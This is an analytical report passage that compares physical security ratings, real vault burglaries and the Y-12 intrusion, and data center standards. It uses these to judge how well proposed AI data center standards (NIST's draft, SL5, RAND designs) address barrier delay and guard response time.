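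GSA publishes its requirements and the names of the products that pass, but it doesn't seem to publish how long each cabinet lasted, how many attempts the testers made or how skilled they were. No report comparable to the Army's on its wall tests is available for these containers. The secrecy is understandable because a list of the weakest cabinets would help a thief, but outsiders can't tell whether 20 man-hours is a cautious or an optimistic figure. An analyst estimating the probability of interruption (P_I) for a SCIF would also lack the spread of the times. The storage rule sets no minimum number of responders and doesn't require them to be armed.

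### People who know the combination

These times apply only to intruders. An employee who has the combination can open the container in a few seconds, and the alarm is off because the office is in use. No response begins, so P_I is zero however quickly the guards could arrive.

The rules limit who can open the lock or enter the room. An office must change a combination when it puts the lock into use, when someone who knows it no longer needs access, and when an outsider may have learned it. Where a SCIF relies on an automated entry system, the manufacturer must certify that it admits an unauthorized person no more than once in 10,000 attempts. That limit applies to impostors, and an authorized person gets in every time or nearly so.

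The remaining defence against copying is control over what people carry. The SCIF specifications treat cameras, audio recorders, phones and memory sticks as risks, and an accrediting official in the United States may admit a device only after its risk has been assessed as low or reduced to low. These controls make copying harder, but they depend on people obeying them or on someone finding the device. If an employee photographs a document, puts it back and locks the cabinet, the next two-hourly inspection will find nothing wrong.

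## Burglaries and break-ins at protected sites

Real break-ins offer a check on the predictions that ratings, path models and storage rules make about attacks. On the timeline used so far, intruders can succeed through a failure of delay (the barriers give way before responders could reasonably arrive), detection (the intruders go unnoticed), assessment (someone wrongly decides that the alarm is harmless) or response (the responders are slow or ineffective).

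One hypothesis is that burglars rarely break through a rated door within its rated time, and that they instead go through a weaker wall or floor or have plenty of time because nobody acts on the alarm. Five well-known vault burglaries and one intrusion at a nuclear weapons plant provide a rough test of this hypothesis.

| Case | What the intruders got past | First alarm or sign | Who judged it | When someone found them or the damage | Loss |
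|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp, 2003 | Vault door, reportedly built to resist 12 hours of drilling | None | Nobody | Monday, after a weekend | At least $100 million (estimate) |
| Fortaleza, 2005 | Vault floor, more than a metre of reinforced concrete | None | Nobody | Monday, after a weekend | About 165 million reais ($70 million) |
| Berlin, 2013 | Vault wall | Smoke, after the theft | A guard | The same morning | About €10 million |
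| Hatton Garden, 2015 | Vault wall, about half a metre of concrete | Burglar alarm, 00:21 on Friday | Police call handlers and a guard | Tuesday morning | About £14 million |
| Gelsenkirchen, 2025 | Vault wall | Fire alarm, just after 06:00 on Saturday | Police and firefighters | Shortly before 04:00 on Monday | €30 million to over €100 million (estimates) |
| Y-12, 2012 | Three fences | Alarms at the fences | Guards on duty | After about 20 minutes | Nothing stolen |

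### Four weekends

Thieves emptied more than 100 safe-deposit boxes in Antwerp's Diamond Centre over a weekend in February 2003. They unlocked the vault door, so its 12 hours of drilling resistance did not delay them. Their leader, Leonardo Notarbartolo, rented an office in the building, so he could visit the vault as a customer. A Belgian court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

In Fortaleza, in north-eastern Brazil, a gang rented a house near a branch of the central bank and set up a sham landscaping business to explain the van-loads of soil they removed. Over about three months they dug a tunnel some 80 metres long to the vault. They took the money during a weekend in August 2005, and staff discovered the theft on Monday. The digging took far longer than the rated delay of any security product, but all of that delay came before detection, so it didn't help the bank.

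The thieves who broke into a cooperative bank in Berlin's Steglitz district in January 2013 dug a tunnel 45 metres long, according to *Schließfächer mit Insiderwissen geknackt*, a report by the German news agency dpa. They left a fire behind, and the smoke led a guard to the break-in.

Early on Good Friday 2015, the burglar alarm sounded at a safe-deposit company in Hatton Garden, London's jewellery district, and the monitoring firm called the police. The Metropolitan Police graded the call as needing no response, and later admitted that its staff had not followed procedure. A guard checked the outside of the building, saw nothing wrong and left. The thieves drilled through the vault wall but couldn't reach the boxes that night. They left on Friday morning and came back late on Saturday with more equipment. The vault therefore held for nearly two days after the alarm, while the police could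 probably have arrived in minutes.

### Gelsenkirchen

In a still unsolved burglary over the weekend after Christmas 2025, thieves broke into a branch of the Sparkasse, a public savings bank, in Gelsenkirchen, western Germany, and forced open almost all of its 3,256 safe-deposit boxes. Hallam's *Germany* (2026), a Deutsche Welle article, reports that they entered from the car park through an emergency exit that someone had manipulated so that it opened from the outside. They then went through several doors to an archive room and drilled through the vault wall, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP 3* (2025).

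| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 27 December, just after 06:00 | A fire alarm reaches the fire brigade and a private security firm |
| 06:15 | Police and 20 firefighters arrive and find no sign of damage |
| 10:45 | The bank's computer records the first opening of a box |
| 14:44 | The computer records the last opening |
| Saturday night | Witnesses see men with large bags in the stairwell of the car park |
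| Early Monday 29 December | A camera films masked people driving out of the car park |
| Monday, shortly before 04:00 | A second fire alarm sounds, and firefighters and police find the hole |

The first fire alarm came from the vault. A locked roll shutter kept firefighters from looking inside, according to the BBC's *The spectacular multimillion-euro heist nobody noticed*. Officials think the thieves may have set off the alarm and narrowly avoided being caught.

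If the thieves did cause the alarm, the response was quick enough. The police arrived within about 15 minutes, four and a half hours before the first recorded box opening. Under the formula for the probability of interruption, guards with that much time are almost certain to arrive before the thieves finish. But the responders were looking for a fire, and without smoke or visible damage, they had little reason to insist on seeing the vault.

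False fire alarms are also common enough to make that judgment understandable. The same branch had four in 13 hours in February 2026, and Polizei Gelsenkirchen's *POL-GE* (2026), a police press release, attributes them to a technical fault. The burglary may have damaged the system, so these alarms don't show how often the system misfired in December.

The burglary may have lasted longer than the four hours of recorded openings. If the thieves forced about 3,100 boxes between 10:45 and 14:44, they averaged one every 4.6 seconds. Several people working at once might manage that, but it seems fast for a job that also involves sorting the contents. Police wouldn't tell Hallam whether the system had stopped recording at 14:44. The men with bags on Saturday night and the car on Monday suggest that the thieves stayed much longer.

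A stronger wall would probably not have protected the boxes. About 46 hours passed between the two fire alarms, and even a Grade XIII strongroom's rating corresponds to only about seven and a half hours of work with the power tool in the earlier example.

The main open question is why the burglar alarm stayed silent. Herbert Reul, the state's interior minister, told the regional parliament that someone might have deactivated or bypassed it, or it might have been faulty. Deutschlandfunk's *Gelsenkirchen* (2026), a radio news item, cites a newspaper report that the system was switched off. Police said in January that they didn't suspect the bank's employees, and Reul saw no firm evidence of inside help. According to dpa's latest report, police have no trace of the thieves.

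The bank and its customers disagree about whether the vault was adequately protected. Michael Klotz, the bank's chief executive, maintained that it met the recognised state of the art and that the thieves had overcome several independent safeguards. He wouldn't describe them, but said in dpa-AFX's *Sparkassenchef verteidigt Sicherheits-Vorkehrungen* (2026) that the bank had renewed its alarm and fire-detection equipment in the previous two years. According to Volksstimme's *Anwalt kritisiert nach Sparkassen-Coup Sicherheitsmängel*, an expert hired by the customers' lawyer, Daniel Kuhlmann, considered it almost certain that modern protection would have prevented the theft. He listed motion detectors in the vault, a mesh lining that raises an alarm when someone drills through it, and hourly patrols around the vault as options.

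A court in Essen has ordered its own expert report. According to dpa-AFX's *Prozesse um Sparkassen-Coup für Gutachten ausgesetzt* (2026), the expert must judge whether the bank should have installed cameras or sensors that detect vibration in the walls, sent regular patrols, or used AI surveillance that might have spotted masked people. The standard is what was usual in the industry before the burglary. The court suspended the first civil trials in July 2026 to wait for the report, and by August customers had filed 18 lawsuits, according to Rundschau Online's *Einbruch in Gelsenkirchen*.

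Nobody knows how much the thieves took, because the bank doesn't know what its customers kept in the boxes. The first estimate of €30 million was extrapolated from the insurance limit of €10,300 per box, so it reflects the insurance cover rather than the contents. One customer claims more than €390,000 for a single box. Investigators later considered a total above €100 million realistic. According to *Kriminalität*, a report on News.de, they were still collecting statements in August 2026, when police compelled 30 box-holders who had missed their interviews to attend.

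### Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the country's most secure sites. Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. They hammered on its wall and defaced it, but did not try to steal anything. They stayed there singing until one guard arrived 20 minutes later, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by POGO, an advocacy group that monitors the federal government.

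The energy department's inspector general investigated within days. *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2012) reports that the sensors had worked and the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.

An officer posted inside the building, next to the point of entry, checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules didn't allow for this purpose. The camera showed the activists cutting a fence, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers also mistook the activists hammering on the wall for maintenance workers, who they said often appeared at night without notice. Managers said such work needed advance approval, and the inspector general couldn't reconcile the two accounts.

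The fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Repairs could wait because Y-12, unlike a sister plant in Texas, did not class its cameras as critical. Another security feature, which the public report doesn't name, had also failed. It would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone, but staff had tested it only by checking that it sent a signal, so nobody knew how long it had been broken.

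The site made up for broken equipment by sending officers to look whenever an alarm sounded. A senior official thought that overusing this practice, along with the false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. The security contractor had also cut nightly patrols inside the site after a request to plan for a smaller budget.

If the three misjudgments, involving the camera, the silenced alarm and the hammering, were independent and each had a one-in-five chance, all three would occur on the same night less than one time in 100 (0.2³ = 0.008). They probably weren't independent, because the guards were used to the same false alarms and the same unannounced workers. Adding another person to judge an alarm helps less than this calculation would imply if that person has learned the same habits.

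Two months before the break-in at Y-12, a performance assessment had found a high probability that the site's systems would detect intruders. The inspector general didn't dispute this finding but noted that the assessment covered only the alarm system, so it left out the guards who had to judge the alarms.

Contractors and federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the failures. Rerunning a path model with the broken devices' contributions set to zero could have helped.

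The response was poor as well as late. The first officer stayed in the patrol car taking a phone call and didn't notice the activists until they walked up to surrender. He didn't draw a weapon or secure the area, and he let them take things out of their backpacks. The scene was under control only once a supervisor arrived, which is arguably the moment to count as the interruption. Supervisors dispatched both officers by mobile phone, which site plans generally prohibited, so there is no complete record of what people said.

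Delay played a smaller part. During construction, the government dropped plans for an additional barrier near the building. One official defended the decision by pointing to the building's strength, while others blamed the budget. The inspector general thought such barriers would have complicated or delayed the intrusion, or perhaps prevented it. They might have kept the activists away from the wall for a few more minutes, but against attackers with explosives, that delay would have mattered only if the guards had reacted to the alarms.

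Leaked test materials also cast doubt on the results of security tests at the site. The government inspected Y-12's guards in the weeks after the break-in, and the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) confirmed that the written test and its answers had leaked. A 2004 inquiry had found that two members of the guard force saw computer simulations of four attack scenarios before a test. It also received reports of similar improprieties going back to the mid-1980s.

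### What failed

| Case | Main failure | What else went wrong | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp | Detection | Nothing that is known | Vault door, unlocked |
| Fortaleza | Detection | Neighbours didn't suspect the soil removal | Vault floor |
| Berlin | Detection | Nothing that is known | Vault wall |
| Hatton Garden | Assessment | Police sent nobody | Vault wall |
| Gelsenkirchen | Detection | Assessment of the fire alarm, if the thieves caused it | Vault wall |
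| Y-12 | Assessment | Slow and weak response, broken cameras, a missing barrier | Fences |

The classification involves some judgment. The police decision at Hatton Garden could count as a failure of response, and Gelsenkirchen could be reclassified under assessment if investigators find that the thieves set off the first fire alarm.

Failures in assessment or response contributed to at most three of the six cases, so the hypothesis is wrong if it means that most break-ins succeed after an alarm. Four of the six went through a wall or floor. Five fit at least one of the two explanations, with Antwerp as the exception. Intruders did not force a rated door within its rated time in any of the cases. The hypothesis is therefore right about the door, but it leaves out the most common problem, that no burglar alarm sounded.

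There is also not enough evidence to call the walls "unrated". A strongroom built to the European standard has rated walls, and the banks may have had ratings they didn't disclose. Klotz declined to discuss individual safeguards. An investigator would need both the rating and the time the thieves spent using tools to show that they beat the rating, and neither is known for most of these vaults.

Six cases would prove little even if they were a random sample. None of the six involved a beaten door, but the true share of such burglaries could still be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The two explanations together account for five of the six, which supports a true share of only 42 percent or more at the same confidence, so they may not account for a majority of burglaries.

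### The attempts that nobody remembers

The cases are also not a random sample. Failed burglaries rarely make the news, and the five vault burglaries all took place over weekends or holidays. Thieves who work undetected for a weekend can get through nearly anything, so a long burglary almost has to involve a failure of detection, assessment or response. Delay is more likely to fail in fast raids, most of which are missing from a list of famous vault burglaries. In raids on cash machines, for example, thieves may leave within minutes, while the alarm is still ringing.

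The same news coverage could come from two very different situations. Suppose 100 gangs attack vaults and the press reports 13 successes, ten through walls and three through doors.

| | Attempts at doors | Success rate at doors | Attempts at walls | Success rate at walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 60 | 5% | 40 | 25% |
| World 2 | 10 | 30% | 90 | 11% |

A vault owner who reads only about successful break-ins can't tell whether a door is much safer than a wall or much weaker.

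Telling them apart would take counts of attempted and completed attacks for each grade of safe or vault, which none of the accounts of these burglaries include. The nearest substitute is a short list of German vault break-ins in Hilpert's *Schließfacheinbrüche*, an article for the public broadcaster ZDF. Besides Steglitz and Gelsenkirchen, it lists a 2021 theft from about 600 boxes at Norderstedt, near Hamburg, and two failed attempts. Three successes in five attempts can't be treated as a success rate, because nobody knows how many other failures went unreported.

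In 2013, a sensor in the vault wall of a Deutsche Bank branch in Berlin's Wedding district raised the alarm, and the burglars left their drill in the wall. In 2021, a cleaner disturbed burglars at Altona, in Hamburg, and they fled. Detection stopped both burglaries, and a stronger wall is not given as the reason in either account. The Wedding and Steglitz break-ins happened in the same city in the same year, and the bank with the alarm kept its customers' valuables, though the two banks may have differed in other ways.

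Manfred Troyke, who lives next door to the bank in Norderstedt, heard drilling for hours one weekend and assumed it was building work. He told Hilpert he would have complained if it hadn't stopped for a midday break. He lost the cash he had put in a box at the bank. European safe testers give noisy tools extra weight, but neighbours may think drilling on a Saturday is normal.

Sascha Puppel, a security expert who often testifies in lawsuits over such burglaries, told Hilpert that since 2002 a German standard has required early detection of attempts to break through. He estimates that about 80 percent of banks comply. If burglars picked banks at random, three successful burglaries in a row would all hit the other 20 percent less than 1 percent of the time (0.2³). His estimate could still be right, because burglars may scout for banks without wall sensors, and attempts at banks with working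 sensors tend to fail and drop out of the record.

Some burglars know more than an outsider could learn by scouting. In August 2025, thieves took more than €3 million from nearly 80 boxes at a savings bank in Güglingen, in southern Germany. A court has since convicted a former employee who knew the bank's security measures, according to dpa. A wall sensor that most burglars wouldn't know about may offer much less protection against a former employee.

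## What data center standards say about physical attack

The rules for bank vaults and classified storage specify times in minutes for at least some walls, doors and alarm responses. A data center full of AI chips may hold more value than most vaults, and its operator can usually show customers several certificates. Most of these certificates cover either how well the site stays online when equipment fails or whether it has certain controls, such as badge readers and cameras. Neither kind specifies how long the building would withstand a break-in.

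### Ratings for staying online

The best-known American standard, TIA-942, comes from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a trade body. It defines four ratings, mostly by redundancy (TIA, 2024). A Rated-1 site has a single path for power and cooling and "limited protection against physical events". Rated-2 adds spare components. At Rated-3, staff can service any piece of equipment without shutting the site down, and the rating "also includes improved physical security". Rated-4 sites are fault tolerant. The cable maker Belden describes the ratings as levels of infrastructure resiliency.

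"Improved" means better than at Rated-2, and the summary doesn't specify a delay time, an attacker or a response time. The first edition of the standard, from 2005, called for bullet-resistant construction at the lobby security counter in its top two levels. This is a kind of resistance rating, but the construction protects the guard and doesn't delay an intruder who walks past the counter. TIA revised the physical security provisions, among many others, in revision C. TIA's *Telecommunications Physical Network Security Standard* (2016) separately covers the security of cables and the spaces they run through.

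The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers around the world, also has four levels, called tiers, from basic capacity to fault tolerance. The tiers describe power and cooling, so a site could reach Tier IV with plasterboard walls and one guard.

Europe's standard for data center security systems, EN 50600-2-5, deals with intruders more directly. It sorts data center spaces into four protection classes, mainly by who may enter. Class 1 is open to the public or nearly so, and Class 4 is limited to named employees with a need to be there. The international series ISO/IEC 22237 grew out of the European one and has a matching part on security. A designer can meet the higher protection classes with doors rated under EN 1627, whose upper classes include minutes of attack with tools, so the design can include a delay time.

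Data centers have walls rated in minutes, but the ratings are for fire. The German trade magazine GIT Sicherheit discusses fire walls and their cable openings as part of data center protection, along with measures against burglary, theft and water damage. A fire rating does not indicate how long a wall will resist forced entry. Layers of plasterboard on studs can hold back a fire for an hour or more, but two men with sledgehammers broke through some of the Army's wood-stud walls in under three minutes.

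### Audits of controls

Customers also ask for audits of the operator's security. The two most common are SOC 2, an American report written by accountants, and certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

For a SOC 2 report, the operator describes its own controls and the auditor tests whether they meet a set of criteria. One criterion is that only authorized people can enter data centers and similar places. An auditor might check that badges stopped working for a sample of employees who left during the year. ISO/IEC 27001 lists physical controls that include secure perimeters, controlled entry and continuous monitoring of the premises. The operator chooses among them based on its own risk assessment and has to justify leaving any out. The companion guidance recommends walls and roofs of "solid construction" but doesn't specify how solid they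 should be.

American government systems use NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its physical section requires agencies to check people's authorization at entrances, keep logs, escort visitors, and monitor the site to detect and respond to incidents. Agencies fill in many of the details. Others also use the controls, including New Orleans ITI, part of the city government. Its *Physical Security Standards for Telecommunications Infrastructure* applies them to telecom rooms and argues that network security is ineffective against an attacker with unrestricted access to the equipment.

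Two optional additions to SP 800-53 come close to a resistance test. Under one, an agency limits access with physical barriers. Under the other, testers try to get past the controls at a building's entrances, with or without warning. Neither is in the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency that chose both would still have to decide how long the barriers should hold and how skilled the testers should be.

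British government guidance for data center owners recommends layers of protection from the perimeter to the server hall, based on the owner's assessment of the risks. Britain's security authorities also run a scheme that rates barriers by how long they resist forced entry, and LPS 1175 provides similar ratings. Owners can therefore choose barriers with a rated delay time, but the data center guidance leaves them to work out how much delay they need.

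| Standard or audit | What it asks for | Minutes of resistance | Attacker | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIA-942 | Redundant power and cooling, with "improved" physical security from Rated-3 | No | No | No |
| EN 50600-2-5 and ISO/IEC 22237 | Spaces classed by who may enter, with access control and intrusion detection | Possible for single doors, through EN 1627 | Left to the site's risk analysis | Left to the site's risk analysis |
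| Uptime Institute tiers | Redundant power and cooling | No | No | No |
| SOC 2 | Entry limited to authorized people | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Perimeters, entry controls, monitoring | No | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Checks at entrances, logs, monitoring | No | No | Left to the agency |
| British guidance | Layers from the perimeter inwards | Through separately rated products | Left to the owner | Left to the owner |

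The claim that data center standards contain no delay-based rating is therefore right for whole sites, because none of these schemes certifies that a site will hold for a given time against a given attacker, or that guards will arrive before it gives way. The claim is too strong for parts of a site. It is weakest for EN 50600-2-5, because requiring an EN 1627 class for the door of a Class 4 room would amount to setting a minimum delay. Anyone who relies on the claim in Europe should check the current edition for such a requirement.

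### What a certificate leaves open

On the example path used earlier, the probability of interruption fell from 0.77 to 0.04 when guards needed 15 minutes to respond instead of five. The site could pass an audit in both cases, because the auditor would find the same fence, doors, sensors, logs and guard contract.

Operators have the least control over the response part of the timeline, because many of them depend on the police. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a Police1 article by a police veteran, points out that an operator's security systems and emergency plan don't show whether the local department has the people, training or equipment for a serious incident. Dispatchers will send whoever is available. The article recommends that companies involve the police chief or sheriff while they are still planning the site, which would at least give them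 a response time to design for.

### Why the industry certifies uptime

Customers pay a data center to keep their computers running, and an outage costs them money immediately. Outages also produce plenty of data. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run that takes weeks. An inspector can test whether a data center tolerates equipment failure by switching off a cooling unit and seeing whether the servers keep running.

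The benefit of redundancy is easy to calculate when failures are independent, but the calculation doesn't apply to sabotage. If a site's only cooling system is out of order 1 percent of the time, the site is without cooling for about 88 hours a year. With two systems that fail independently, both are down 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But a saboteur who can reach both systems will break both, so the second one adds only the time it takes to get to it.

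Inspectors have much less evidence about break-ins, which are rarer and which companies seldom report. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a policy report written with graduate researchers at Columbia University, notes that no rule requires data centers to report physical intrusions, so neither officials nor the public can judge how common they are. A certifier would therefore have no record of attempts from which to judge how well Rated-3 sites resist burglars.

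Spending follows the same priorities. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, puts physical protection at 5 percent or less of the construction cost of many data centers, and sometimes below 1 percent for large companies building at scale. She is a partner in a security firm and the association represents companies that sell security equipment, so both have an interest in a larger share. The percentage alone doesn't show how well these sites are protected, since 1 percent of a $10 billion campus is still $100 million.

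### The case for leaving out minutes

Operators seem to have had little reason to justify the lack of delay times in minutes, because few customers asked for them. Kleyman (2026), in *The New Front Line*, an article for the data center association AFCOM, recalls that operators cared about fences, guards, cameras, badges, cages and logs but treated physical security as "a mature function". He thinks that attitude is now out of date. According to the American Security Project, 61 percent of professionals in AFCOM's latest survey named physical security as a leading threat to American data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024.

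Industry bodies and their lawyers argue for flexibility. TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* supports industry-led frameworks. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), urges companies to comment on NIST's work so that it leaves them enough flexibility in their technical and operational duties. A fixed number of minutes would suit some sites badly. Ten minutes of delay, for example, is more than a building with armed guards inside needs and far too little for one that waits half an hour for the police.

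This is a good argument against setting one number for everyone, but a standard could require each operator to measure its own response time and show that the delay after the first alarm is longer. The operator would still be free to hire more guards instead of thickening the walls.

Operators could also point out that walls do little against insiders, the people most likely to cause harm. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. In an interview on The CyberWire's *Is AI security actually a physical problem?*, Mark Houpt, security chief of the data center company DataBank, discusses hostile states that use insiders to disrupt operations. Operators can guard against that threat with badges, logs and background checks, but not with a TL-30 door. Still, the surveys measure how often breaches happen, not how much is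 lost, and an operator that holds one very valuable model may care more about a rare attack by a capable outsider.

Some physical attacks don't involve entry either. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). In the United States, people have thrown or launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, the American Security Project reports. A server hall door rated to resist attack for several minutes would have made no difference in any of these cases. Spare capacity at another site would help, so the industry's practice of certifying redundancy is useful here. But spare capacity also makes theft easier if the operator keeps a copy of the model's weights at each site.

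### NIST's draft and its missing half

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. At about that time, *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no separate effort to set cybersecurity requirements for them and proposed a six-layer framework, with physical access as one layer. NIST published its first response, draft SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026.

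The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides the computing environment into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and lists threats that include model theft, poisoned training data, insiders and tampered firmware. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security sites can limit how fast data, including stolen weights, moves through their gateways, but they propose no rate. They also warn that when a training run is spread over several data centers, attackers can target the network links between the buildings.

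Guo and Tomlinson leave out the buildings, including the site perimeter and physical infrastructure, as well as power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel. They write that these "will be covered by a correlative initiative", but they don't name the initiative or give a date.

Comments on the draft closed on 25 September. By mid-November 2026, NIST had not announced a revised version or the companion work on buildings. Another NIST draft, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), came out on 21 September and is open for comment until 30 November. It is a general guide for all kinds of industry on how to protect systems such as building automation and physical access control from hackers. Following it could keep someone from unlocking a door remotely but wouldn't make the door harder to break down.

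A public workshop that NIST held on 22 and 23 July gives the best indication of what the companion might contain. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the workshop was part of its work on standards for AI data centers and included construction and physical security among its topics. The agenda, NIST (2026), lists a talk by Bennett Tomlinson, co-author of the draft, on a framework for an AI data center security standard. A RAND researcher presented a standard for SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels. The group behind the SL5 draft standard presented an overlay on ICD 705, the directive for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

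That last talk matters most for delay because an AI standard built on the rules for those rooms could adopt their response times, which are often at least as long as the walls are meant to hold.

NIST has the background to do better, since its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, timed attacks on barriers in the 1970s. The draft's co-author works at NIST's AI center, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

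Although the companion is voluntary, Wiley Rein points out that the finished SP 800-239 may be written into contracts, as SP 800-53 was when the government required its contractors to follow it. If the section on buildings listed only badges, cameras and fences, contracts could spread that list just as widely.

### Two reviews and a federal baseline

Tomlinson also wrote the most detailed of the 2026 reviews, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, before the NIST draft appeared. The review compares widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that the standards work well in ordinary data centers but weren't designed for this kind of site, although many of their controls apply to this kind of site too.

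Most of the six gaps he identifies are digital. For example, traffic between machines inside a training cluster is too heavy for the usual inspection tools, and the saved checkpoints of a training run are portable copies of the model. On physical security, which is also one of the six, the review stresses that state attackers make physical attack routes more important, and that data center standards outside classified settings rarely do enough about emanations, stray signals that an eavesdropper can use to reconstruct data. The summary of findings doesn't mention delay or response time.

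He recommends starting with SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay that adapts them to AI. This is quicker than writing a new standard, and companies already know SP 800-53. But the high-impact set omits the barrier control and the entrance tests, so the overlay would have to add delay requirements explicitly.

The American Security Project's June 2026 report focuses more on keeping AI services running. It recommends that the government make AI data centers the 17th critical infrastructure sector and set federal baselines for cybersecurity and physical security. A mix of state and sector rules now covers private data centers, but few of these rules set a minimum for physical security. No federal rule requires background checks for private data center staff, though federal systems in commercial clouds must meet physical security requirements.

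The detailed recommendations include minimum cybersecurity standards that depend on the sensitivity of the work, the size of the site and its reliance on shared power and water, but they don't describe the proposed physical baseline, in minutes or in any other way. The report estimates that cyber and physical defences will need an extra $2 billion or more by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion for computing. That is 0.4 percent, a smaller share than the one Dunton finds too low. The source given for the security estimate is a commercial guide to data center prices.

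The reviews aren't independent, since the American Security Project cites Tomlinson's review and Tomlinson later co-wrote the NIST draft. Their agreement that current standards fall short is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

Other public efforts have also left out resistance to physical attack. In September 2026 the American National Standards Institute invited standards bodies to discuss gaps in data center standards. Its draft agenda, *U.S. Data Centers Standards Roundtable* (2026), lists cybersecurity under security, and reliability, resilience and safety under buildings, but does not mention physical attack. WilmerHale's list of growing federal requirements for developers covers only reviews of foreign investment, rules on sensitive data and export controls.

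Even federal data centers may lose the minimum requirements that a 2023 law set for them. Udinmwen (2026) reported in June, in *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires*, that the law would soon lapse with no replacement in sight. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged lawmakers to renew or replace it (Briseño 2026, *GAO Urges Congress To Reauthorize Data Center Law*).

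One of the American Security Project's proposals would put large AI data centers under the federal incident-reporting rules now being prepared for critical infrastructure. This would help whether or not a baseline specifies minutes of delay. If the reports covered attempted as well as successful break-ins, and gave the times of the first alarm and the first responder's arrival, officials could compare how sites performed. The public record of vault burglaries doesn't allow that comparison.

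## Applying the model to an AI data center as a building

Some attacks on an AI data center require someone to enter the building. Thieves can carry off servers, a spy can open one and fit a device that leaks data, and a saboteur can wreck the machines or their cooling. The timeline of detection, delay and response covers all three, but guards have longer to catch thieves, who still have to get out, than to catch a saboteur. A spy succeeds only if nobody notices, so even an inspection the next morning can defeat the attack.

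The value of the hardware alone would justify a vault. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* cites an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI computing capacity, including infrastructure. That is about $5 million per 100 kilowatts, roughly the power that one dense rack of AI servers uses. By comparison, the highest sum in Wertheim's table of recommended insurance for safes is €800,000.

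### Two proposals for stopping a state

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that started in March 2025 and includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the group's first draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art. The attackers can spend years on the operation and have up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

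Any machine with a network path to the protected models has to stand in a Red Zone, a room that follows ICD 705, the American rules for rooms holding the most sensitive intelligence. Most of the physical rules for these rooms serve detection:

| Rule for a Red Zone | Part of the timeline it serves |
|---|---|
| Security in depth, such as fences, building access controls and controlled areas around the room | Detection |
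| Entrances with two interlocking doors and sensors that notice a second person slipping through | Detection, and some delay |
| Walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, and no windows unless safety codes require them | Delay, with no time stated |
| Sensors at every entry point and motion sensors inside | Detection |
| Alarm response within five minutes for open storage and 15 for closed storage | Response |
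| Two cleared people present at all times, who escort everyone else | Detection of insiders |
| Radio shielding around rooms and racks | None, because it stops eavesdropping |

A server running a model can't sit in a locked filing cabinet, so the five-minute limit for open storage seems natural for a data hall. This is stricter than the federal storage rule, which allows 15 minutes for open storage with security in depth.

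RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that run trained models but don't train them. The design divides the computers into separate sections, connects them through data diodes (links that carry data in one direction only), and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical parts. Because connectivity is limited, the software is fixed, and few people may enter, RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says operators could build them today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. The narrower purpose probably explains much of the difference.

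Comer and Young, a RAND researcher and a consultant, make similar choices in their slide presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They start with the losses the owner wants to avoid, then remove every step and feature the site can do without. The resulting data center has almost no staff on site, accepts few physical deliveries, and may operate only intermittently. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data center.

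Fewer people and deliveries make anyone moving around the building easier to detect. But the barriers are no stronger, and an almost empty building has nobody nearby to respond.

### Whether the guards arrive in time

Thiergart and colleagues set a response time but state no barrier delay to match it. RAND's summary of its design mentions neither.

The ICD 705 specifications fill only part of the gap. They include reinforced walls credited with five minutes of delay, but these walls are optional for open storage with security in depth, which the SL5 draft requires. Unless the task force excludes that option, a Red Zone could meet the rules with plain plasterboard walls.

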